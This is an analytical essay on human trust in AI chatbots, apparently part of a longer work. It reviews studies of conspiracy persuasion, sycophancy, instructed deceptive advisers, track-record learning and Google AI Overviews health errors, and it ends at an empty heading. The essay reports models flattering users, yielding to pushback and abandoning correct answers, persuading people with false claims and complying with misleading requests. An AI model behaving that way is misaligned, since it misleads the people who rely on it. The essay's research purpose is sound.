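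A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false. When participants named a conspiracy that had really happened, the conversation did not reduce their belief in it. In a follow-up experiment, the effect disappeared when the researchers told the model to persuade people without using facts. Participants therefore seem to have responded to the evidence. In Landes and colleagues' experiment on moral advice, by contrast, giving people good reasons worked no better than giving them none.

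Most participants heard a largely accurate case against their theory and still kept most of their belief in it. If the chatbot's position counts as zero belief in the theory, a 20% fall in belief corresponds to a weight of advice of 0.2, which is substantial underreliance when measured against the truth.

In the original experiment the chatbot always argued for the side the evidence supported, so researchers could not tell whether it was persuasive because it was right. Costello and colleagues tested this in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). They asked 2,724 Americans about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, and instructed GPT-4o to argue either for or against it. A version with its safeguards removed raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it. The standard version did much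 the same, so OpenAI's safeguards had little effect. People also liked the chatbot better when it argued for the conspiracy, and came away trusting AI more.

Two results were more encouraging. A second, corrective conversation undid the new beliefs, and GPT-4o was much less able to promote a conspiracy when instructed to use only accurate information. That instruction gave true claims an advantage, but people did not see through false arguments well enough to create one on their own. True claims also had no clear advantage in an experiment with repeated conversations.

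Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, showed how this can happen without any instruction to deceive. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models that tried to change their minds. Packing the conversation with factual claims worked best, while tailoring the arguments to the individual made little difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told GPT-4o to focus on giving information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. A model that has to produce many facts in a few minutes may run out of true ones, and the reader, who can't check twenty claims while reading them, responds to the quantity.

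A little arithmetic shows how much a convincing argument should count. Suppose a chatbot can make a convincing case for a true claim with probability t and for a false claim with probability u. Someone who hears a convincing case should then multiply her odds that the claim is true by

t / u

If t is 0.9 and u is 0.3, a person who was 50% sure should become 75% sure. If both are 0.9, she should stay at 50%, however good the argument sounded. An instruction to be accurate lowers u, and so does training that makes a chatbot refuse to argue for falsehoods. Users in these experiments could not see the instructions, and neither can users of ordinary chatbots. They have to rely on something other than the argument, such as the chatbot's results in independent tests. The conspiracy experiments show that people respond to what looks like evidence, which counts against the idea that they accept whatever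 a machine tells them. But a change of mind is not a sign that the new belief is true.

### One answer where experts give several

A chatbot can also mislead someone without making a false claim, by presenting one side of a real dispute as the answer. A person who asks three doctors how wine affects her heart may hear three opinions and learn that the question is open. If she asks a chatbot, she gets one answer and may not learn that doctors disagree. The same thing happens on X when fact-checkers would have disagreed about a post but Grok replies with a single verdict.

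Grok gave mixed verdicts on a fifth of the posts it assessed, so chatbots can convey doubt. But readers can't tell when a firm verdict rests on firm evidence. Grok named a source or gave a link in only 30% of its answers, according to Wack and Warren. In another 60%, it referred vaguely to reports or searches, which left readers no specific source to check. The chatbots in the BMJ Open audit gave almost all of their answers confidently and declined to answer only two of the 250 questions.

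beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that in NewsGuard's tests on false news stories, ten leading chatbots declined 31% of questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had begun to search the web. Over that year, the share of answers that repeated the falsehood rose from 18% to 35%. The share that debunked it must also have risen, from 51% to 65%. The chatbots had replaced refusals with a mixture of right and wrong answers, much as the film participants did when they had an AI to ask.

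A chatbot may express doubt too late in its answer. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. The chatbot attributed the story to a French magazine, which had never published it, and described the supposed report. It did not say until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. A reader who stopped after the first paragraph would have seen only the false story, attributed to a respectable source.

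Having chatbots present two sides to everything would be the wrong way to fix this. On questions that experts have settled, a balanced answer invents a disagreement, which is why the BMJ Open researchers marked answers down for false balance. A chatbot can give good answers to both the parent who asks about the measles vaccine and the woman with the wine only if its answers reflect how far experts agree as well as what most of them think. None of the audits measured this directly, since they checked only whether chatbots gave the agreed answer to questions that already had one.

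### Agreement that adds no evidence

Chatbots can also be sycophantic, shifting their answers toward the user's opinion. This is particularly harmful in a dispute, because people often consult a chatbot to find out whether they or their opponents are right. If the chatbot repeats a user's view in better prose, the user may count it as an independent opinion.

How often this happens depends on how a user expresses her view. In the vaccine test by Reis and colleagues, none of the 33 answers to the "convinced believer" accepted the myth. Half of NPR's questions in July 2026 assumed that a false story was true, and the chatbots debunked the story for about three-quarters of all the questions. Even if they did so for every neutral question, they must also have done so for about half or more of the leading ones.

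These tests involved single questions, but people in a dispute tend to argue back. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous and colleagues asked three models, including GPT-4o, questions about mathematics and medicine, then contradicted their answers. The models gave way in 58% of cases, changing a wrong answer to a right one in 44% of all cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 15%. Giving way often improved the answer, but only because the user in the test knew the correct answer when the model was wrong. A mistaken user will see only the harmful changes, from right to wrong. The models were most likely to abandon a right answer when the objection included an invented citation, which a person might paste in from an unreliable website.

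A model can also go along with a request that conflicts with facts it knows. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, asked models to write messages telling people that a brand-name drug had new side effects and to take the generic instead. In one request the two were Tylenol and acetaminophen, which are the same drug. The models could match the brand names to the generics, but the GPT models complied every time. All these models are at least a year old, and newer results on leading questions suggest that the problem has shrunk for well-known falsehoods. How current models respond to several rounds of pushback on less familiar questions matters more for real disputes.

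The effect on what the user should believe is easy to calculate. Suppose she is 60% sure of her view on a yes-or-no question, and the chatbot is right nine times in ten when it answers independently. If it agrees with her, she should become 93% sure. Now suppose that it simply echoes her on a share s of questions and answers independently on the rest. Her odds of being right should then rise by a factor of

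(s + 0.9(1 − s)) / (s + 0.1(1 − s))

If s is 0.15, she should be about 85% sure after the chatbot agrees with her, but only 72% sure if s is 0.5. If she doesn't know about the echoing, she will feel 93% sure in either case.

Unlike agreement, disagreement deserves full weight whatever s is, because it occurs only when the chatbot answers independently instead of echoing her. In this example, it should reduce her confidence from 60% to about 14%. People who dismiss a chatbot when it contradicts them and feel reassured when it agrees are giving more weight to the weaker evidence.

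A user can reduce s by not revealing which answer she hopes for. Asking again can also help if she doesn't argue for her side. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better answer the second time if the user asks them to look at and summarise the evidence and sources. Replying "are you sure? I read that it's safe" also gets a second answer, but the user's own claim influences it.

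## Whether people learn from a chatbot's track record

Someone who uses the same chatbot for months could learn how far to trust it, but only if she finds out which answers were right and changes how she treats the next one. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, people who received both feedback and payment rejected more wrong answers. But every chatbot gave a random mix of right and wrong answers, so nobody could discover that theirs was especially reliable or unreliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports four preregistered experiments that varied the track record itself. Over four conversations, an adviser was always right, right half the time or never right. The adviser then argued against the participant's answer to a fifth question.

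### Thirty questions and five conversations

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The researchers wanted questions that have a definite answer but that people often get wrong. One asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone drops a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. It falls, because the rock displaces its own weight in water while it is in the canoe, but only its own volume once it sinks. In a trial run with 90 students, 19% got this right. The average over all 30 questions was 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

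The researchers then chose five of each participant's questions for the conversations. In the first two experiments, the first four covered the participant's two most confident right answers and two most confident wrong answers, since people should learn most about an adviser from questions they feel sure about. The adviser agreed with the participant on two of the four and disagreed on two. For the fifth, the researchers chose at random between the participant's right and wrong answers, then used the question with the least confident answer in that group. The adviser always disagreed on this question, so it was right about half the time whatever its earlier record.

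The adviser was GPT-4.5, with hidden instructions to argue for a particular answer and permission to lie. Conversations could last up to five minutes but averaged just over one. Participants read a warning that the adviser might not always be correct. In these first experiments, their instructions didn't mention that it was an AI.

The main result is how often people ended up with the adviser's answer to the fifth question. Some of them would have changed their minds anyway, especially if they had been guessing. With c as a person's first confidence, written as a fraction, the researchers put the chance of this at

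(1 − c) / 2

By this formula, the rate of switching by chance ranges from zero for someone who is completely sure to 50% for someone who is purely guessing. In the first experiment, average confidence in the fifth answer was 21%, so the baseline was about 40%.

| Experiment | Feedback | Record: always right | Record: right half the time | Record: always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Answers people were unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
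| 2. Answers people were unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3. Confident, correct answers | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3. Confident, correct answers | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3. The same, with a bare hint | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| 3. The same, with a bare hint | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |
| 4. Confident answers, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4. Confident answers, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

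### With and without the right answers

The 123 students in Experiment 1 saw the correct answer after every conversation, and they learned from it. The difference between 95% and 61% is too large to be chance, but the middle group did not differ reliably from either of the others on this measure. Over the first four questions, the always-wrong adviser went from winning 56% of disagreements to winning 35%.

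But people learned much less than they could have. On a question with two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because you can pick the opposite of whatever it recommends. Here, that meant keeping the first answer every time. Instead, 61% of people switched to the answer of an adviser they had just seen fail four times in a row, still well above the 40% baseline. They rated that adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, another case of people relying heavily on a source they trust little. Switching did little harm to accuracy, because the researchers had made the advice on the last question right about half the time. Accuracy on that question went from 51% before the conversations to 47% after them, while confidence in the answer rose from 21% to 76%.

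Experiment 2 was the same except that its 128 students never saw the correct answers. Without that feedback, the adviser's record made no difference. Jones and colleagues had predicted that people would pick up some indirect signs of a bad adviser, as they had in earlier experiments on advice between people. In one of those, advisers estimated the dates of historical events, so an implausible date, such as 1450 for the US constitution, could reveal a bad adviser. Advice to choose one of two options contains no such clue, and a fluent argument can make an implausible answer look reasonable.

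Participants could tell true claims from false ones to some extent. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first question, 88% switched to its answer if that answer was right and 54% if it was wrong. Their later ratings also showed some awareness that the always-right adviser had made fewer mistakes. Yet people who had resisted false claims were just as willing to follow the same adviser on the fifth question. They seem to have rejected the claims without thinking much worse of the adviser. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

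Without feedback, people can also judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them. The experiments ruled this out by making every adviser agree half the time, but ordinary chatbots differ in how often they agree with users. Suppose a user is right on seven out of ten yes-or-no questions. A chatbot that is always right will agree with her on seven, and one that repeats her answers will agree on all ten. If she counts agreement as success, she will rate the second chatbot above the one that is always right.

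### Talking people out of correct answers

Experiment 3, with 420 students, made persuasion harder than in the first two experiments, which had used answers that people barely believed. The fifth question was the one that each person had answered correctly and most confidently, with an average confidence of 95%, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. By the researchers' formula, fewer than 3% would switch by chance.

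Among people who talked to the adviser without feedback, 38% gave up the correct answer if the adviser had always been right before, and 48% did if it had always been wrong. That difference could easily be chance, and it gives no sign that people learned. When people did get feedback, the adviser's record again made a difference. The always-wrong adviser talked people out of the correct answer 21% of the time, which was not reliably above the baseline, and the always-right adviser did so 67% of the time.

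These people had correctly learned that the adviser was good, and that lesson led 67% of them into a mistake. The feedback had also taught them to doubt their own confidence. They had answered two of the first four questions confidently and wrongly, so by the fifth they knew that they were right only half the time when they felt sure, while the adviser had been right every time. It was reasonable to defer on that evidence. Someone who relies on a chatbot with an excellent record will usually benefit, but will have little protection when it is wrong.

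Some participants got a message that stated an answer without reasons, instead of a conversation. These hints changed 17% of minds overall, compared with 42% for conversations. When participants got feedback, a good record made hints more persuasive too, and the researchers found no reliable sign that it helped conversations more. People may learn how often a source is right in much the same way whether or not it talks with them, and conversation may have a separate persuasive effect.

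Flattery may be part of that push. Across the conversations from all four experiments, an AI adviser that complimented the person in its first message was more likely to persuade them, even after the researchers allowed for what the person had written first. The researchers didn't assign the flattery at random, so this doesn't prove that it worked. In the first three experiments, people who dislike effortful thinking were easier to persuade, as the reasoning tests would suggest. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade than anyone else.

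### Human advisers

In Experiment 4, some participants got advice from GPT-5 and others from a fellow participant who had the same instructions to persuade. The participants were American adults recruited online, with an average age of 37, and everyone who received advice also got feedback. Across all five questions, including those on which the adviser agreed with them from the start, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first question, they switched to the AI's answer 83% of the time and to the human's 50% of the time.

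This looks different from the investment experiments by Musso and Kappes, in which human and AI advisers had about the same influence. Here the advisers had to make their own case, and the humans were at a disadvantage. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's, and on 48% of the questions they had to argue against the answer they had given. The comparison therefore reflects the quality of the arguments more than a preference for machines. Participants didn't know which kind of adviser they had. Nearly everyone who talked to the AI guessed correctly, compared with only about half of those who talked to a person. People who mistook their human adviser for an AI followed the advice about as often as those who didn't.

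A good record helped AI advisers much more than human ones. On the fifth question, AI advisers that had always been right won 90% of the time, and those that had been right half the time won 55%. Human advisers with the same records won 51% and 45% of the time. Their explanations may have cancelled out the credit they earned for right answers. When humans defended a true answer, 35% of their conversations contained a false statement, compared with 5% for the AI. One human adviser claimed that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". A participant who later learned that this adviser's answer was right could still reasonably suspect it was luck.

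### When true claims had an advantage

If true claims were consistently easier to defend, people would have some protection even from a chatbot whose record they couldn't judge. To test this, Jones and colleagues pooled the first and last questions on which the truth of the AI's claim was unrelated to its record. The AI won 81% of disagreements when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. Nearly all of the advantage for true claims came from people who were initially confident. The researchers estimate that true claims were about one point more persuasive than false ones for someone 50% confident in her answer, and about 17 points more persuasive for someone 90% confident.

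People who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to be talked out of it, mainly when that answer was right. The estimated chance of being talked out of a right answer fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence, while for a wrong answer it fell only from 83% to 77%. People who were confident and right presumably knew something that contradicted the false argument. But people can't tell from the feeling of confidence alone whether they are right, and 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

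True hints had no such advantage when they came without an argument. In Experiment 3, without feedback, people followed 25% of the true hints that contradicted them and 32% of the false ones. People needed to hear an argument before they could notice its weakness. In Experiment 4, human advisers did much better with true claims than with false ones on the last question (65% against 33%). The AI also did better with true claims on that question (78% against 63%), but the difference could be due to chance.

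The AI did worse with false claims partly because it sometimes conceded. Across the four experiments, it conceded in 8% of conversations when assigned a false answer, but only once in 1,467 conversations when assigned a true one. The hardest case was a question about a jar of sourdough starter that doubles every day and is full on day 10. The jar is half full on day 9, and GPT-4.5 conceded more than half the time when it had to argue for day 5. Without the conversations in which the AI conceded, the overall advantage of true claims was no longer quite reliable. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. If newer models follow instructions more strictly, users will less often see an AI abandon a false argument.

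### Error or deception

After the conversations, participants rated how likely it was that the adviser had simply been mistaken, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. In Experiment 1, participants whose adviser was always wrong knew that it had misled them but couldn't tell why. They rated the two explanations almost equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7.

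What a user should do after a wrong answer depends on why the chatbot gave it. If the chatbot is bad at physics riddles, she should stop asking it about physics but can still ask it for recipes. If someone has told it to mislead her, she should stop asking it about anything that person might care about. The participants could hardly have worked out the reason from five short chats, because a fluent argument for a wrong answer reads much the same whether the chatbot is mistaken or following instructions to mislead. They were probably right to be undecided.

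The same design limits what we can learn from the experiments about everyday mistakes. GPT-4.5 could have given the right answers to these questions, but it argued against them as persuasively as it could. An ordinary chatbot that gets something wrong isn't set up to defend the error, so it might contradict itself or back down when the user objects, and people might then notice more errors than they did here.

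### Does trust only fall?

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is lost rather than gained. They had expected people to be wary at first and to trust the adviser more as it proved accurate. But in Experiment 4, people chose the AI's answer in 83% of disagreements on the first question, when it had no track record. After four correct answers, they chose it in 90%, which was not a reliable increase.

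The evidence that a good record doesn't increase trust is weaker. An adviser that begins at 83% has little room to improve, and that first-question figure was inflated because the adviser was right more often on the first question than on the last. On questions where the adviser was right about as often as it was wrong, a perfect record raised the AI's success from 74% to 90%, though this increase was less certain under another comparison. Experiment 3 left more room for change in both directions. Without feedback, the AI talked about 43% of people out of their correct answers. With feedback, a perfect record raised this by about 24 points and a record of failure lowered it by about 22. So people seem to reward a good record when they start with a strong belief of their own, though some of the increase in that experiment probably came from learning that their own confidence was unreliable.

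A different kind of study also found that people trusted an AI little more after it succeeded. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a course schedule with a simulated university adviser. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course and an AI assistant caught the mistake. People trusted the adviser less after an error, even though everyone ended up with a valid schedule. But they did not trust the AI more for catching it, possibly because they already expected software to catch such mistakes.

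### How much should four mistakes count?

Ordinary learning from experience can produce the same pattern without any bias. Suppose a woman's trust in chatbots is worth ten past answers, of which eight were right. She adds each new answer she can check to the tally, so she expects the next one to be right with a probability of

(8 + right answers seen) / (10 + all answers seen)

A user might expect a chatbot to be right 80% of the time, as if she had already seen it answer 8 of 10 questions correctly. If its next four answers are right, her estimate rises 6 points to 12/14, or 86%. If they are wrong instead, it falls 23 points to 8/14, or 57%. The failures change her trust more because she expected success.

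At 57%, she still thinks the adviser is more likely to be right than wrong, so following it isn't absurd if she is also unsure of her own answer. On the study's scale, a confidence of 21% means she thinks she has about a 60% chance of being right. If her judgment and the adviser's are independent, she should give the adviser's answer about an 80% chance of being right when its record is perfect, 62% when it has been right half the time and 47% when it has always been wrong. Switching is justified in the first two cases and close to a toss-up in the last. People in Experiment 1 switched 95%, 80% and 61% of the time, which is more often than these chances justify but in the same order.

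Many participants must have used chatbots before, and longer experience makes learning slower still. If a participant has seen a chatbot answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly, four more wrong answers would lower her estimate of its accuracy only from 80% to 77%. It would be odd to discard a hundred observations because of four, so slow learning is reasonable in that sense.

However, this tally assumes that every answer is equally likely to be right, and four failures in a row should make her question that. A source that is right 80% of the time has only a 1 in 625 chance of getting four answers in a row wrong. Suppose she had initially allowed a 5% chance that this adviser was right only 10% of the time. After four failures, she should be about 96% sure that it is that unreliable, and should put the chance that its next answer is right at only about 13%. Good experience with other chatbots,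 or with the same chatbot on other subjects, does not rebut this reasoning. The students were slow to consider that their adviser might differ from what they were used to, and that is harder to defend than a cautious tally.

Outside the laboratory, she would rarely see a streak like that, because she would seldom learn the right answers in quick succession. If she finds out the truth about one answer in twenty, she will have checked only five after a hundred questions. Even if the chatbot is right only 60% of the time on that subject, there is about a one-in-three chance that she will have seen no more than one mistake.

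### What people report from everyday use

The students in the first three experiments had a handful of short chats about riddles that meant little to them, and earned nothing for being right. Everyday users have hundreds of conversations over months or years, some about things that matter a great deal to them. In Experiment 4, older adults also learned from feedback, but there was no group without feedback to compare them with. Surveys of ordinary users can help fill these gaps, though they don't measure what people actually do.

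One small study appears to show trust growing with use. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys of students and staff at a German university campus over about six months. The share who believed all of an AI's results on simple problems were correct rose from 22% to 25% and then to 48%. Daily AI use rose from 52% to 96% over the same period.

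About 19 people answered the question in the first round, 32 in the second and 23 in the third, so the rise is from four people to eleven and could be chance. The sample also changed as some people left and others joined, so the later group may have been more trusting from the start. The other answers don't show a general rise in trust either. On simple problems, the share who thought at least most of the results were correct went from 83% to 78%. Some people moved up from "most" to "all", but the share choosing only "some" also grew slightly. On complex problems, the share who thought all the results were correct went from 5% to 18% and back to 5%.

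Even if the rise was real, it might have been sensible. The study's example of a simple problem was working out 20% of 150, and anyone who has watched a chatbot do such sums for six months has good grounds to expect the next one to be right. Believing that the chatbot is "always" right is still risky, because a person who believes this has no reason to check and so will see few of the mistakes that could change her mind.

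Many people keep trusting chatbots even after they notice an error. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about chatbots' hallucinations, or plausible but false statements. About two-thirds of the chatbot users among them had come across one. Of the users, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor drop and 31% a significant loss.

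No change in trust can mean different things. One participant was already very sceptical, so a false answer only confirmed their expectations. Others may have trusted chatbots too much before and continued to. The 31% is also hard to interpret, because some people learned about hallucinations only from an example in the survey and lost trust while filling it in. Months of use hadn't lowered their trust, presumably because nobody had pointed out the earlier mistakes.

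Some participants described trust that depended on the stakes. One trusted the information completely when a mistake would be acceptable, but "if it has to be correct, then it's more like 70-80%". This is quite reasonable as a description of reliance, though not of accuracy, since a chatbot isn't more accurate when the answer is unimportant. The same level of trust can justify accepting a film recommendation and checking a drug dose. Ryser and colleagues also found that 38% of users claimed to check every answer and 51% to check some. Those figures are probably too high, because some who claimed to check everything also mentioned accepting summaries as they were.

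### From one subject to another

A record is useful only if it comes from questions like the one at hand. In the BMJ Open audit, chatbots answered questions about vaccines and cancer better than questions about nutrition. If the woman with the wine had previously got good answers about her vaccinations, she would have a favourable record on the wrong subject.

People seem to expect an AI to be good at everything. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) gave 203 people sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated how many questions they had got right and how many another person or an AI had. Those who never saw the real scores put the other person 0.8 questions ahead of themselves and the AI 3.0 ahead. They also expected the AI's results to vary less from subject to subject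 than a person's. That expectation was wrong in this experiment, because the researchers had matched the AIs to the human players in each subject.

Participants who saw the real scores adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end, they still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 questions higher than an equally accurate person. They learned faster and more completely than the participants Jones and colleagues studied, but each score covered 12 questions, so they had seen results for about 50 to 70 questions by the time their learning slowed. They also only had to estimate the scores, with no adviser trying to change their minds.

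People usually learn little about a chatbot's other abilities from seeing one answer. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected nearly 19,000 judgments about questions from 79 tasks for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Each participant estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants didn't change their estimates.

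This finding is compatible with the idea that trust carries over between subjects. If people begin with high expectations in every subject, and an answer in one subject doesn't change their expectations in another, then they will keep trusting a chatbot's nutrition answers until they see it make a mistake about nutrition, even if they have already seen it make one about physics.

When people do generalise, they may wrongly assume that a chatbot that can solve hard problems can also solve easier ones. Vafa and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user who sees it solve the advanced problems will naturally trust it with the basic ones. She might make fewer mistakes with a weaker model that could do only arithmetic, because she would have no reason to trust it with calculus. The researchers used their data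 to predict which questions people would entrust to real models after a short interaction. Larger models served people better when mistakes had minor consequences, but when the consequences were serious, people became overconfident about the largest models, and a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions they gave it. Those models are now old, and this result depends on predicted choices rather than observed ones. But the same problem can arise with any chatbot whose abilities differ from the pattern people know from each other, in which someone who can do the hard thing can nearly always do the easy one.

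Everyday feedback makes this worse because it comes mostly from questions that are easy to check. A user can run computer code or taste a recipe, but she can't see how a glass of wine affects her heart. Suppose 80 of her 100 questions are checkable and the chatbot gets 95% of those right, but only 60% of the other 20. Its overall accuracy is 88%, but she sees only the results that are 95% correct. If she applies that figure to the wine question, she overestimates its accuracy by 35 percentage points, even though she has correctly counted every result she could check.

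She could test the chatbot by asking it a nutrition question she already knows the answer to, which is better than relying on its success with recipes. A wrong answer would be a useful warning, but a right answer would prove less, because the nutrition facts she knows are probably well known, and a chatbot is more likely to get those right than the disputed question she wants to ask.

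## AI search summaries and whether people check the sources

A user can check a disputed answer by reading the pages it came from. Google's AI Overviews, launched in 2024, seem to make this easy. A language model writes these summaries, and Google places them above its ordinary search results with links to their sources. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, cite the company's figure of more than 2 billion users and point out that many of them, unlike people who open a chatbot, may not realise a machine wrote the answer.

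Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending American searches in March and April 2026. Google displayed a summary for 64.7% of the searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the others. The woman with the wine will probably get a generated answer without asking for one if she searches Google for "is red wine good for the heart". An unrequested answer can still affect what people do, as it did when the film participants saw the AI's answer beside every question.

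### The Guardian's investigation

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that some of these summaries gave misleading health advice. Its best-known example was the search "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". According to Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'*, the newspaper found that the summary gave many numbers with little context and did not account for the patient's nationality, sex, ethnicity or age.

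British health charities had noticed the same problem in early 2025 and described it that May in Patient Information Forum's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*. Family doctors often order these tests, and patients who receive their results without an explanation search for one online. The range in the summary was accurate only for adult men. Three of the summary's sources were American and one was Indian, and the charities warned that its figures could differ from British ones by up to a factor of ten.

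Even correct figures would not have been enough. Some people with serious liver disease have normal results, and a fifth of those with results outside the range have a healthy liver. Patients need to know this as much as they need the range, because otherwise they may skip their next appointment after a normal result.

Another summary told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect". Many patients need such foods to keep their weight up, and those who lose too much weight may not be well enough for treatment. The Guardian also found a summary that listed the pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, when it screens for cervical cancer.

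Google then removed the summaries for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that both searches now led to short excerpts from ordinary web pages. But Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* reports that "LFT reference range" and "LFT test reference range" still produced summaries at first. LFT stands for liver function test, and patients may well see the abbreviation on their results and search for it. At the end of the month, the British Liver Trust (2026) welcomed the changes but warned that other wordings could still produce misleading answers.

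### Google's defence

Google replied that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information "was not inaccurate" and that high-quality websites supported it. It told Tom's Guide that many of the examples were incomplete, which made the full context hard to assess. It said the pancreatic cancer summary cited reputable sources, including Johns Hopkins University, and that the right advice about fat depends on the patient.

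That last point has some merit. The pancreas makes enzymes that digest fat, so fatty food causes problems for some patients, and a reputable website may advise them to limit it. A summary could report that advice accurately and still harm a patient who is losing weight. If Google's account is right, opening the cited page would not have revealed the problem, because the page would have given the same advice. The patient would have needed a second source that disagreed, or a dietitian who knew her case.

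A summary can cite credible sources and still make claims they don't support. Xu and colleagues broke 7,491 summaries into 98,020 separate claims and had a language model compare each claim with the pages the summary cited. The cited websites were more credible on average than the ordinary results on the same page, but 11.0% of the claims lacked support. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims and contradicted or disagreed about another 4.1%. The average summary made about 13 claims, about 1.4 of them unsupported. Summaries that drew on better sources did not match them noticeably better.

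An unsupported claim can still be true. One summary said that tickets for the Coachella music festival were available on AXS, a site that none of the cited pages mentioned. The researchers also left out social media pages, although YouTube, Facebook and Instagram were among the five most cited sites, so some of the missing support may have been on those pages. A claim that matches its source counts as supported even if the source is wrong. Half the searches were about sport and only 74 of the summaries were about health, so the 11% is a poor guide to medical answers.

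Those 74 summaries came from 278 trending health searches, so more than a quarter of the searches still produced a summary two to three months after the Guardian's reports. In August, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries* that Google now opens some summaries to full length automatically, which pushes the ordinary results further down. In November, Google published a document on how it chooses the links in its summaries, which Schwartz (2026) covered in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*.

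Outside pressure on Google has also grown. In June a German court held the company liable for false answers in AI Overviews, according to *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026). A month later, the American nonprofit Common Sense Media rated Google's search AI an "unacceptable risk" for children after running more than 2,600 searches from child accounts. The problems the nonprofit found included inaccurate information, according to *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (Bonggolto, 2026). Google disputes the findings.

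### Errors and harm

The Guardian and the charities showed that some summaries were wrong or left out information a patient needed. The experts described harm that could result, such as a patient with liver disease missing a follow-up appointment, but the published accounts include no documented case of a patient being harmed.

A lack of reported harm is weak evidence of safety, because nobody is well placed to notice the harm. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI health guidance hurts someone, no record exists outside the platform, users have no channel for reporting it, and independent researchers cannot measure the consequences. A woman who skips an appointment because her numbers looked normal may fall ill years later, and her doctor is unlikely to ask what she once read on Google.

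The charities' own figures don't fill the gap. In a survey of the Patient Information Forum's members, 49% had seen inaccuracies about their subject in AI Overviews, but we can't infer from this what share of summaries were inaccurate. At the charities' meeting in March 2025, half of the organisations reported falling web traffic and about a tenth reported fewer calls to their helplines. Some of the people who stopped calling may have needed help, and others may have found a good answer elsewhere. The charities also have a stake in this because they lose readers to the summaries, but that doesn't make their medical corrections less sound.

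The MS Society, a charity, discovered by chance that an AI Overview had treated primary and secondary progressive multiple sclerosis as stages of one illness. They are separate diagnoses with different treatments. The charity published a web page that answered that exact question, and the summary then changed to the right answer.

### How often people click

Patients could protect themselves from some of these errors by opening the sources, but few people do. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing records of 900 American adults for March 2025. Of the 68,879 different Google searches in the records, 18% produced an AI summary.

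| What people did next | Page with a summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Pew could not see the pages as people had seen them, so it ran the searches again in April and may have misjudged which ones originally had a summary. It also counted a session as ended if someone left the browser for as little as five seconds.

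Summaries appear more often for long queries and questions, and people might click less after those searches even without a summary. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, reanalysed the same records, controlling for the wording of the search and each person's habits. The differences remained, but the gap in clicking was smaller for longer queries, and the gap in ending sessions was smaller for questions. Health searches are often long questions, so the headline figures may overstate the effect of summaries on them.

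A field experiment provides better evidence that the summaries themselves reduce clicking. In *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen used a browser extension to remove AI Overviews from Google for a randomly chosen group of participants. When a summary appeared, people clicked on 39.8% fewer ordinary results, and they were no more satisfied with their searches. PPC Land reports that all 1,065 participants used desktop Chrome, and that searches ending without any click rose by 34.5%.

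### Why a low click rate isn't proof of overreliance

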